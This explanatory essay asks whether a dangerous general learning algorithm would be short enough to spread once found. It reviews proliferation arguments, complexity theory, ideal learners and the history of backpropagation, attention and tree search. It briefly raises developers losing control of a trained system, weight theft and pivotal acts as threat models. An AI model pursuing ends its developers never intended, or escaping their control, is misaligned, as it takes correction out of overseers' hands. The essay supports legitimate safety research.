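# Would a dangerous general learning algorithm be simple enough to spread once discovered?

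## The argument that a simple learning algorithm would spread

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer improves at a task by working through examples, so no programmer has to write out the rules. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns those examples into skill. Nearly all of today's best-known AI systems, including chatbots and coding agents, come from running learning algorithms for weeks or months on very large collections of text, images and other data. Many researchers expect such methods to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including research and engineering.

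Some people who think AGI could be catastrophic also worry about who will be able to build it. If the method fits on a few pages, other groups may have it soon after the first group finds it. The spread of a dangerous capability to many actors is usually called proliferation, a term from nuclear weapons policy. The worry rests on several separate claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

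### What a developer needs

Building a capable AI system takes a core learner, data, compute and engineering skill. The core learner is the procedure that turns data into skill, as distinct from anything it has learned. Data includes documents, images, recordings and the results of the system's own trial and error. Compute is the amount of calculation, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). Engineering skill is the ability to turn an idea on paper into a working system, which includes keeping thousands of chips synchronized and noticing early that a training run has gone wrong. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

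The core learner is also different from its product. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with the weights at random values. The program makes a prediction (the next word of a document, for instance), measures its error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

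w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of weights, L(w) is the error, ∇L(w) is the list of slopes showing how the error changes with each weight, and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this step many times. The rule fits on one line, though the whole learner also includes the layout of the network and the choice of error measure. Anyone can memorize the rule and leave a building with it, but the trained weights are too large to memorize. A hundred billion of them, at two bytes each, fill 200 gigabytes.

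On the other hand, someone who has only the core learning algorithm still has to find the data, compute and skill to train it, while someone who copies the weights has a finished system that can answer questions using far less compute than its training took.

"Dangerous" here describes a trained system that could cause mass harm. Someone might misuse the system, for example to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or its developers might lose control of it and be unable to stop it from pursuing ends they never intended. The algorithm itself is harmless until someone uses it to train a system, and an algorithm that produces a dangerous system with a vast amount of data and compute may produce a mediocre one with less. The algorithm matters to safety because it can enable more people to build a dangerous system, and how many more depends on the other three ingredients.

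### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The core learner behind a dangerous system is short; a few pages would hold a full statement of it.
2. A method that short soon leaks from the group that found it, or other groups find it again.
3. Many of the people who then know the method can afford to use it.
4. Secrecy, law and control of hardware cannot stop them.

So, not long after one group can build a dangerous system, many groups can.

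Premise 2 contains two mechanisms, leaks and rediscovery, that call for different defenses. A short method leaks easily because one employee can explain it in one conversation. Perfect secrecy would prevent leaks, but other groups working on the same problem from the same published clues might still find a short method on their own.

The conclusion requires all four premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. That figure covers only this way for dangerous capability to spread. It could spread even if premise 1 is false, because a thief who copies the weights of a finished system doesn't need the learning algorithm. And if training a system with a short algorithm cost a hundred billion dollars, the algorithm would spread, but few people could afford to build a dangerous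 system with it. Simplicity would remove one barrier among several, and nobody could restore that barrier once the algorithm was known.

### Three versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, made an early version of this argument in the book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He judged AI harder to contain than nuclear weapons because inspectors can watch for plutonium and enriched uranium, while computers are already in wristwatches and dishwashers. He wrote that "only" missing knowledge separates the world from dangerous AI. As an analogy, he asked readers to imagine that lumps of uranium too small to explode had powered cars and ships everywhere before any physicist thought of the chain reaction.

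Yudkowsky's claim in that passage was that the better the hardware, the less a builder has to understand. He did not claim that the missing knowledge would fill just a few pages. His extreme case is natural selection, which produced human intelligence with no understanding and an enormous amount of brute force. He turned the trade-off into a mock law, which says that the IQ a person needs to destroy the world falls by one point every year and a half. For the same reason, he expected little from controls on supercomputers, though he allowed that regulation might work on a small set of extremely expensive machines. That exception looks much larger now than it did in 2008, because the leading systems have come out of enormous data centers, and a hobbyist could not have built one with knowledge alone.

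In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a short essay for the research group AI Impacts, Asya Bergal (2020) described a future in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She thought this particularly likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, if software limits progress more than compute does, if the compute available to individuals grows quickly while unsafe AGI stays the more direct extension of existing techniques, and if organizations are bad at keeping software secret. Secrecy could fail because of poor security or because outsiders are willing to extort researchers.

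Bergal's argument rests on premises 2 and 3 and on a condition missing from the four premises, that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones. Without that condition, many builders might just produce many safe systems. She does not assume that the algorithm is short. As evidence, she cited the state of the field in 2020, when large organizations made most of the progress, smaller teams followed close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources, and a company that became secretive risked losing recruits. She presented her argument as an intuition and asked whether others found it worth taking seriously.

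One commenter doubted that the cheap reproductions would continue for long. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image recognition, compute had cost less than researchers' time, so the first teams had little reason to economize until compute became the larger expense. Another commenter replied that it hardly matters who finds the savings. In this commenter's view, a brand-new algorithm, as an undiscovered learner would be, should get much cheaper within a year, because nobody has yet found its shortcuts or learned to divide its work among many chips. A familiar algorithm that barely succeeds on the world's largest cluster might take a couple of years. Both comments are guesses, but measurements of training efficiency can partly check them.

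The fullest recent version of this argument is Oliver Sourbut's *Is the Cat Out of the Bag?*. He published it on the LessWrong forum in April 2026, adapting a memo he had written a year earlier for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He argues that many others will build what the first developers build, since compute gets exponentially cheaper and know-how spreads because AI techniques are "typically simple and easy once discovered".

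Sourbut starts with what he calls the stupidest possible approach, which is to imitate evolution in a large, open-ended simulated world. The code would be quite simple. Nobody has enough compute to make it work, but he thinks a few more decades of growth in computing might provide it, and then almost anyone could blunder into AGI. He treats this as an outer limit and expects better ideas to arrive long before then, because the range of plausible designs is narrowing. He lists six candidate techniques for keeping a system coherent over long tasks, including summarizing earlier work, storing notes for later retrieval, and periodically folding the system's history into its weights. He suspects that some selection of these could be enough. He adds that by 2021, as a computer scientist outside the leading companies, he had a good sense of a plausible route to general AI.

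Six techniques allow only 63 possible selections (2⁶ − 1), few enough for a well-funded group to search. But each technique has its own settings and variants, and Sourbut grants that identifying a range of designs does not produce a finished one. His slogan also applies only to single techniques. A system built from two hundred simple tricks is not simple, and a rival who learns ten of them does not know the whole system. So the essay supports premise 2 better than premise 1. His recollection of 2021 is some evidence from an outsider, though people remember their correct forecasts better than their wrong ones.

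Sourbut also gives a very rough ranking of what speeds the spread. The theft, leak or deliberate release of trained models and training algorithms comes first, followed by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Cheaper compute and more plentiful data come next. Published papers are fifth, ahead of rumor and the movement of staff between companies. If that ranking is about right, much of the spread happens without passing on the core learner, because distilling a model or copying its weights transfers what the model has learned. He adds that none of these trends is inevitable. Very tight security could weaken some of them, and chip prices might stop falling if a few buyers hoarded the supply.

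On premise 4, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists five developments that make control harder: small models, hidden models, models that users augment after release, decentralized training and operation, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. None of these requires a new algorithm, but they suggest that a regime designed to monitor a few large, visible developers would already have gaps by the time a short learning algorithm that was cheap to run appeared.

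### Short or long, cheap or costly

Much of the disagreement is about how long a description the core learner needs and how much compute it takes to train it into a dangerous system. "Cheap" can mean that a small company could afford the training, and "costly" that only the largest firms and states could.

Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) argues that a well-designed mind should do more than a human with less data and fewer computing operations. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who takes the brain as his model, forecasts a learner that needs perhaps one chip to equal one person. Sourbut's imitation of evolution is short but needs a prohibitive amount of compute, and many people would place present methods near it, as fairly short ideas that use enormous amounts of compute. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky online in late 2008, is the best-known defender of the opposing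 view that capability comes from a great many separate, hard-won pieces. Bergal's scenario involves an algorithm that needs little compute, but does not specify its length.

| | Cheap to run | Costly to run |
|---|---|---|
| Short to state | The efficient mind of *What I Think, If Not Why*; Byrnes's brain-like learner. For policy: hardware controls do little, so defenses have to be ready before the discovery. | Sourbut's imitation of evolution; present methods, on one reading. For policy: control of large computing clusters buys time, which cheaper chips then use up. |
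| Long to state | A big stock of tricks that together make training cheap. For policy: protect code, staff and weights, since outsiders must steal or rebuild the whole package. | Many hard-won pieces, each needing large experiments. For policy: few can build it, so governments can regulate those few directly. |

A learner that is expensive to run can become cheap to run as chips and methods improve. Several different learners could also produce the same capability. If Yudkowsky's trade-off holds, a short learner that is expensive to run probably exists, and a longer, cheaper one may exist too. It is unclear whether any learner is both short and cheap to run, and whether anyone would find it before the others had already changed the world.

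### Whether a few builders come first

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made that point about timing in a reply to Bergal. He argued that a couple of people will be able to build AGI before many can, and that one of them probably will. Things would then get a lot worse or a lot better very quickly, so the world would never reach a point where many people are building AGI. He allowed two exceptions. One is a large hardware overhang, where the world already has far more computing power than the new method needs, combined with poor secrecy about the method. The other is a ban on AGI research that works for some time and then fails, by which point many groups are able to build AGI.

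Another participant disputed the word "probably". Each actor able to build an unsafe AGI might have only a 1 percent probability of doing so, because of laws or a shared understanding of the risk. The first one would then appear, on average, when about a hundred actors were able to build it. If each of n actors builds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one has built is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, that chance is 2 percent for two actors and 63 percent for a hundred. If p is 30 percent, it is 51 percent for two actors. Kokotajlo's reply depends on p being high. The independence assumption is weak, since one frightening accident or one treaty would change p for every actor. Someone in the same discussion reported meeting two people who considered building AGI an important goal, neither of them noticeably cautious, which does not favor an estimate of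 1 percent, though the sample is very small.

Another objection was that the first AGI might not matter so much. If progress is gradual, one system might cost $10 billion to deploy, while a hundred slightly weaker ones cost $100 million each and a million still weaker ones cost $10,000 each. Each tier would then cost $10 billion in total, and the weaker systems together would outweigh the best one. The participant who made this argument conceded that it fails if copies of the best system are cheap to run.

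Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to the proliferation argument. He thought the outcome would probably depend mostly on the first AI to cross some threshold of ability, and concluded that this AI must be safe. He also described the alternative, in which any single hostile AI could destroy humanity and no friendly AI could stop people from building more AIs, so someone would eventually build a hostile one.

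Building the first AGI does not settle the outcome unless its builders also stop others from building one. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a later LessWrong essay, considers a case where the first AGI does exactly what its owners want, but they decline to carry out a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to keep anyone else from building one. AGIs able to improve themselves then keep multiplying, and the many-builder world still arrives, only later. Kokotajlo's sequence holds if the leaders are able and willing to stop others, and a short, cheap learning algorithm would leave them the least time to do it.

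## What "simple" means for a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm can be simple in at least four ways. It can be short to state, easy to find, cheap to run, or easy to get working. The argument that a dangerous algorithm would spread depends on each of these at a different point, and it is easy to argue for one and then assume the others. A short method leaks easily even if it is expensive to run. How hard the method is for outsiders to find on their own has surprisingly little to do with its length. Whether they can then use it depends on the running cost and on how much trial and error it takes to turn the written method into a working system.

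### How the four come apart

Simulated evolution is again the clearest case of a short method that takes a prohibitive amount of compute to run. The program needs a world with a scarce resource, a population of digital creatures that copy themselves with random errors, and a rule that removes creatures that run out of the resource. A crude version fits on a page or two, and the idea is in any biology textbook. But biological evolution took billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and a simulated version may also be hard to get working. Nobody knows which features of the real world made intelligence an advantage, and a simulation whose creatures never became intelligent would use just as much compute as one that succeeded.

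A method can also be long but take little computation to run. A table of the best move in every tic-tac-toe position (there are 5,478, counting finished games) is tedious to write out, but anyone patient could compile it, and looking up a move takes almost no calculation. A program that finds the same moves by searching ahead fits on a page but needs far more calculation per move.

A recent proof in theoretical computer science was short but very hard to find. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential-time hypothesis, according to which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time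 Refutation* (2026), OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, and two researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, which an internal Claude model had discovered. A month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, built on an idea that specialists had missed for 27 years.

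How hard an idea is to find also depends on who is looking. The shortest statement of the 3-SAT algorithm was the same length in 1999 as in 2026, but by 2026 AI systems had joined the search. Decades of human failure to find a better core learner are therefore weaker evidence that one will stay hidden than they would be if only humans were looking.

The 3-SAT algorithm also shows that an algorithm can be "fast" in theory but not in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's method only tries every setting until the input reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The gain is so small because the exponent in the running time is proportional to n log log n / √(log n). For a million variables, that is about 0.97n (taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring a hidden constant),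 barely less than n.

A written description is least informative about whether a method is easy to get working. For example, when the one-line training rule, w ← w − η∇L(w), is applied to a toy error with two weights, L = 50u² + 0.005v², each step multiplies u by 1 − 100η and v by 1 − 0.01η. If the step size η is 0.021, each step multiplies u by −1.1 and the error grows without limit. If η is 0.019, training is stable, but v needs about 3,650 steps to fall by half. A difference of about 10 percent in the step size therefore determines whether training works slowly or fails completely, and the rule does not specify the step size. A real network has billions of weights, and nobody can read off a safe step size from the formula. Engineers have found remedies for this problem, many of them also short, but the remedies have settings of their own.

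### Measuring length

The description length of a procedure is the number of bits in its shortest full statement. Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact. For any string of symbols x, it is the length of the shortest program that prints x:

K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }

Here U is a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and |q| is the length of the program q in bits. A string that repeats "01" a million times has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself.

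Changing the universal computer used to measure complexity changes every measurement by at most a fixed amount, because one universal computer can simulate another with a program of fixed length. Mathematicians usually ignore that amount, but it matters when the claim is that an algorithm fits on a few pages. For example, a training script of two hundred lines may use public software libraries thousands of times its length, and it is written for a reader who already knows what a gradient is.

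I think we should leave out the libraries when judging whether an algorithm is simple enough to spread, because everyone already has them and a thief has to copy only the rest.

"A few pages" means the length of a description written for a competent engineer in a given year. That description gets shorter as the field accumulates shared tools and textbooks.

### Ideal learners that nobody can run

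Some definitions of an ideal learner are extremely short. The best known is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Bits arrive one at a time, and the learner gives a probability for the next one. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about where the bits come from, and gives a program of length ℓ a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. Programs that predict the data badly lose weight, and the learner's forecast is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

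The guarantee is strong for something so short. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives the general result for mixtures of this kind. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log w, where w is that predictor's starting weight. For a predictor with a weight of 2^(−1000), the excess is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a related result, that a rival can beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that someone has built information about the data into the rival beforehand.

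However, nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Computing the exact weights would require knowing which programs keep producing output and which get stuck forever, and no program can work that out in every case. A computer can approach the right weights from below, but it has no general way to tell how close it is.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action with an ideal agent called AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

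aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The parentheses after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, and m is the last cycle of its life. The final sum applies Solomonoff's weighting to whole environments by adding up the weights of all programs q that would produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. The square brackets contain the total future reward. The alternating max and Σ average this reward over what the environment might do, with the agent making its best choice at every later step.

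Hutter himself calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". A restricted version, AIXItl, considers only agents of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents it as more intelligent than any other agent within those limits. A computer could run AIXItl, but each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, and for agents of 1,000 bits, 2^l is about 10^301. A much looser approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small form of poker from scratch, without being given the rules. This was impressive in 2011, but the system was far from dangerous.

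AIXI shows that a specification of ideal behavior can be short. Perfect chess also has a short specification, which is to examine every possible continuation and pick the best, but it doesn't help anyone win a full game because there are far too many continuations to examine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on where AI might go after AGI, describes the theory of universal AI as well understood but attributes the past decade's gains in efficiency largely to many incremental changes. Hutter and Shane Legg, who have both worked on that theory, are co-authors of the report.

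### Levin search

Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973, is an algorithm that a computer can run. It handles problems whose solutions are quick to check, and *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives its pseudocode in a few lines. The algorithm runs all possible programs side by side, checks their outputs, and stops at the first correct solution. In the version that is easiest to picture, the first program gets every second step, the second program gets every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

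The standard version of Levin search gives a program of length ℓ a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the running time. If that program would solve the problem in T steps, including the check, Levin search solves it in at most 2^ℓ × T steps. *The New AI* says the multiplier "may be huge", but it does not grow with the size of the problem. By the usual standards of theory, which ignore constant factors, Levin search is therefore as fast as the best algorithm for every such problem, even if nobody has discovered that algorithm. In practice, the multiplier makes the search far too slow. It is about a billion for a 30-bit program and about 10^3853 for a single page of code (40 lines of 40 characters, or 12,800 bits).

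Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the multiplier to 5. His algorithm searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within some time limit, then runs the program with the best limit. This adds a fixed delay that doubles with every extra bit of proof, so for a one-page proof the number of steps has more than 3,800 digits. Hutter also shows that, ignoring such constants, the fastest program for a problem is among the shortest that provably solve it. Shortness and speed therefore hardly conflict in theory, but they do conflict in the constants, which determine how much the program costs to run.

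In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet people prove hard theorems and design nuclear weapons. He infers that brains contain a fairly efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. Every bit a programming language wastes doubles the search time, so the brain's internal language would have to be very economical. He admits that this is just a feeling, and leaves open whether any search algorithm comes within a factor of ten of the best possible on all but finitely many cases.

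We can shrink the constant by choosing a language in which useful programs are short. But the language then contains knowledge the programs would otherwise need, so the full description length must count it. Evolution had a very long time to shape whatever language brains use, though the size of the genome puts some limit on how much information it could encode.

Learning fits Levin's scheme at least roughly, because it can be treated as a search for a short, fast program that reproduces the data so far, and each candidate is easy to check. So a short, general, computable learner already exists, and computer scientists have had it for half a century without anything dangerous coming of it. The first premise of the argument for spread is interesting only if it means a learner that is short and also needs little enough computation for somebody to run it.

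### Legg's theorem

A theorem published in 2006 by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, seems at first to rule out learners that are both short and powerful. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* considers programs that read the bits of a sequence so far and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data, so only its length matters. The theorem concerns all sequences that some program can print, and the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest such program.

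Legg's Lemma 3.2 shows that a short program can learn to predict very complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever has a complexity of at least half a million bits, yet a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no errors after the first million bits. That predictor ignores the data, but a slightly longer program that searches for repetition can learn any repeating pattern, even one whose repeating block is a million random bits long, because it gets those bits from the data.

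The bad news comes from a construction that, as Sterkenburg explains, goes back to an argument of the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Take any predictor p. Run it before any bits have arrived, and write down the opposite of its guess. Run it on that bit and write down the opposite again, and continue forever:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

Suppose p first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat. The construction gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and p is wrong every time, even though the pattern is easy to spot. If p instead predicts 0 and then always predicts that the bits will alternate, the construction gives 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and p is again wrong every time. Random guessing doesn't help much, because the construction can always choose the bit that p is less likely to predict.

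The program that prints the opposite sequence is p with a short loop around it that flips each guess. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of the loop and is the same for every predictor.

The proof of Theorem 4.3 now takes a few lines. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn its own opposite sequence, ω, so the complexity of ω must be greater than n. Therefore

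n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, and so K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. Legg shows that this limit is nearly exact, because a predictor of roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits can learn all of these sequences. This predictor stores the number of programs up to n bits long that keep printing forever. It runs every program of up to n bits until that many have printed enough output to make a prediction, then predicts the next symbol using the first one that matches the data. For n = 1,000, the stored number takes about 1,020 bits to write down. No general procedure can calculate it, so there is no practical way to find this predictor, even though it is fairly short.

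Legg also proved that, above some level of complexity n, no consistent formal system of mathematics can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. He put this threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of the system, and concluded that very general prediction algorithms would have to be found mainly by experiment.

### What the theorem leaves open

Legg's theorem allows a short program to be a powerful learner, though that is not evidence that one exists. A program of 10,000 lines, with 40 characters per line and 8 bits per character, is 10,000 × 40 × 8 = 3.2 million bits long. By the theorem, it cannot learn every sequence whose complexity is much above 3.2 million bits. The theorem does not rule out its learning a vast range of sequences below that level, or many far above it in the way that Lemma 3.2 describes. Even a five-page program, with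 50 such lines per page, is 80,000 bits long. Compression would reduce both figures several times over, but they would still be large.

The theorem also covers every sequence that a program can print, but a learner in the real world needs to predict only the kinds of sequence that the world produces. Legg's Lemma 6.2 shows that a short, fixed predictor can be enough for a restricted class of sequences. The predictor learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, discards those that disagree with the data, and uses the first remaining program to predict the next bit.

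The sequences that defeat this predictor are extremely slow to compute, and Legg traces the trouble to that slowness. At the 300th bit, 2ⁿ is already about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is hard to see what natural process would produce such a sequence, although the statistician Schervish once remarked that nature, as far as he knew, did not face the same computability limits as statisticians.

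But the predictor in Lemma 6.2 is another short learner that takes too much computation to be practical. By the hundredth bit, it may need about 6 × 10^60 steps for one guess. A version of the theorem that is harder to dismiss applies to learners that are practical to run. Generating a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess takes barely more computation than running the predictor, so for every practical predictor there is a sequence that is practical to generate and that it never learns. Someone with a copy of a trained model could produce one. This offers little reassurance about safety, since a system that can't predict such a sequence might still be very good at chemistry.

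Sterkenburg argues that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. A dangerous core learner would need assumptions that suit the actual world, and whether it could be simple depends on how many bits those assumptions take to specify. A handful of general assumptions, such as that objects persist and that most causes act nearby, might fit on a page, but the assumptions might fill a library if chemistry, language and social life each need their own. Legg's theorem is compatible with both possibilities.

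### Short code, enormous weights

A learning algorithm that fits on a page can still produce an enormous model. A model with 200 gigabytes of weights is 500,000 times the length of the 10,000-line program, and nearly all of the useful information in the weights comes from the training data. One commenter on the LessWrong essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* asked whether the source code of an intelligent system would include the fact that tires are usually black. If it did, the commenter argued, the code would have to be horrifically complicated, because the world is. Otherwise, the code would have to define a learning algorithm that finds out about tires for itself. That algorithm might be simple and readable, but the commenter noted that so was the one behind GPT-3, an early large language model that people generally regard as inscrutable.

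The essay applies Legg's theorem to transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. Their training algorithm is fairly simple, but the trained model, which can pick up new patterns from the text in front of it, is highly complicated, as one would expect of a powerful predictor. The comparison is loose, because the theorem applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, and no chatbot does that. The essay also speculates that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, and that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise, because a perfectly compressed object has no regularities left.

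Another commenter replied that a well-understood design could at least block particular failures, which seems right. But a learner's source code specifies how the weights change and reveals very little about what they will contain after months of training. Someone who obtained the few pages of code could check every line and still not know what the trained system could do or would try to do.

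## Were the main advances of the past simple?

Theory allows for a short, powerful learning algorithm that somebody could afford to run, but it gives little reason to expect one. People who do expect one mostly argue from history. They say that the ideas behind today's AI systems look short when written down, so the next one probably will too.

Four advances make a fair test: backpropagation, attention, Monte Carlo tree search, and the reinforcement learning that made language models better at reasoning. Each has a rule that fits on a line or two. It is less obvious how small a working program can be, how long each rule existed before it mattered, and what people were missing until then.

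### Backpropagation

The training rule w ← w − η∇L(w) uses the slope of the error for every weight. Backpropagation calculates all of these slopes with one run forward through the network and one pass backward, which together take roughly three times the computation of a single run. Estimating the slopes separately, by nudging one weight at a time and running the network again to see how the error changes, would take a billion runs per training step for a network with a billion weights.

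It relies on the chain rule of calculus, by which rates of change multiply along a path. Take a two-layer network with one weight in each layer. The input is x = 2 and the first weight is w₁ = 0.5, so the hidden value is h = w₁x = 1. The second weight is w₂ = 3, so the output is y = w₂h = 3. If the right answer is 5, the error is L = (y − 5)² = 4. Working backward from the error:

∂L/∂y = 2(y − 5) = −4

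∂L/∂w₂ = −4 × h = −4

∂L/∂h = −4 × w₂ = −12

∂L/∂w₁ = −12 × x = −24

Both weights have negative slopes, so both should rise. With a step size of 0.01, w₂ becomes 3.04 and w₁ becomes 0.74. The output is then about 4.5, and the error drops from 4 to 0.25. The saving comes from the third line. In a large network thousands of weights may feed into h, and the calculation for each of them reuses the −12. (Real networks also bend the hidden values, for instance by replacing negative ones with zero, because otherwise two layers could do no more than one.)

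Many people found this method independently. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson derived the same backward calculation around 1960 to work out efficient flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa gave it in general form for computer programs in a 1970 master's thesis, and Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it in the mid-1980s. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the article that made it famous. These repeated discoveries are good evidence that people rediscover short methods, and most of the discoverers weren't competing with anyone.

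The method had some early uses (banks read checks with it in the 1990s), but it did not take over the field until 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in the annual ImageNet contest. They trained it on 1.2 million labeled photographs for five or six days, using two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games but well suited to this kind of arithmetic. The right label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3 percent of the test photographs, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The rule had been public for 26 years by then, but the field had lacked the photographs, the chips, and a few further tricks that were themselves short.

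### Attention

In the sentence "the cat slept", a network that is processing "slept" should draw on "cat". Older language networks read from left to right and carried along a running summary of what they had read. In 2014 researchers added attention, which gives the network direct access to every word in the sentence. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the running summary and kept the attention. They named the result the transformer. Its central rule is:

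Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For each word, the network uses learned weights to calculate three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these lists, and d is the length of a query. Softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose "slept" has the query (2, 0, 1, 0), and the keys are (0, 1, 0, 0) for "the", (2, 0, 0, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0, 2, 0) for "slept". Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding the products gives scores of 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into shares of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the three values are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the output for "slept" is about (6.7, 2.4), which comes mostly from "cat".

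Researchers already had this formula, except for the division by √d. Without the division, scores grow with the length of the lists, d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64. At that length, a typical undivided score would be around 8, and softmax would give it about 3,000 times the share it gives a score of 0. They suspected that such large scores make the slopes too small for training to work well.

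The formula is only one part of the transformer. The original had two stacks of six layers, with eight attention calculations side by side in each attention step. It also had shortcuts around every step, a normalization after each one, and sine waves to mark the position of each word. Even the step size had a formula of its own:

η = 512^(−0.5) × min(s^(−0.5), s × 4000^(−1.5))

Here s is the number of training steps so far. The step size rises steadily for 4,000 steps to a peak of about 0.0007, then declines. Nobody could derive that schedule from the attention rule, but all of these details fit in one conference paper.

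The largest version of the transformer trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and scored 28.4 on a standard measure of English-to-German translation. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a combination of several models that used about three times as much compute. The transformer's lead over older designs turned out to grow with scale.

According to a footnote in the paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the running summary with attention, and Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled formula. Niki Parmar built and tested "countless model variants", while Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on the software. So most of the labor the footnote describes went into finding a version that worked well.

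### Tree search

A program that looks ahead in chess or Go can't examine every continuation, so Monte Carlo tree search takes a sample of them. In each round the program follows a line of play from the current position, adds one new position at the end, and estimates who is winning there. It then adds that estimate to the running average of every move along the line. Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006. In the same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the best-known rule for choosing which move to follow:

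score = Q + c√(ln N / n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c = 1 and the program has run 100 rounds, trying move A 80 times with an average of 0.60 and move B 20 times with an average of 0.50. A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries B next. If B's average stays at 0.50, their scores will be about equal after about 20 more tries of B. A student can program this for tic-tac-toe in about a hundred lines.

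DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It was a complicated system that had learned from a database of human games, used separate networks to choose moves and judge positions, and played out random games to the end. A year later, AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the random playouts and merged the two networks. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

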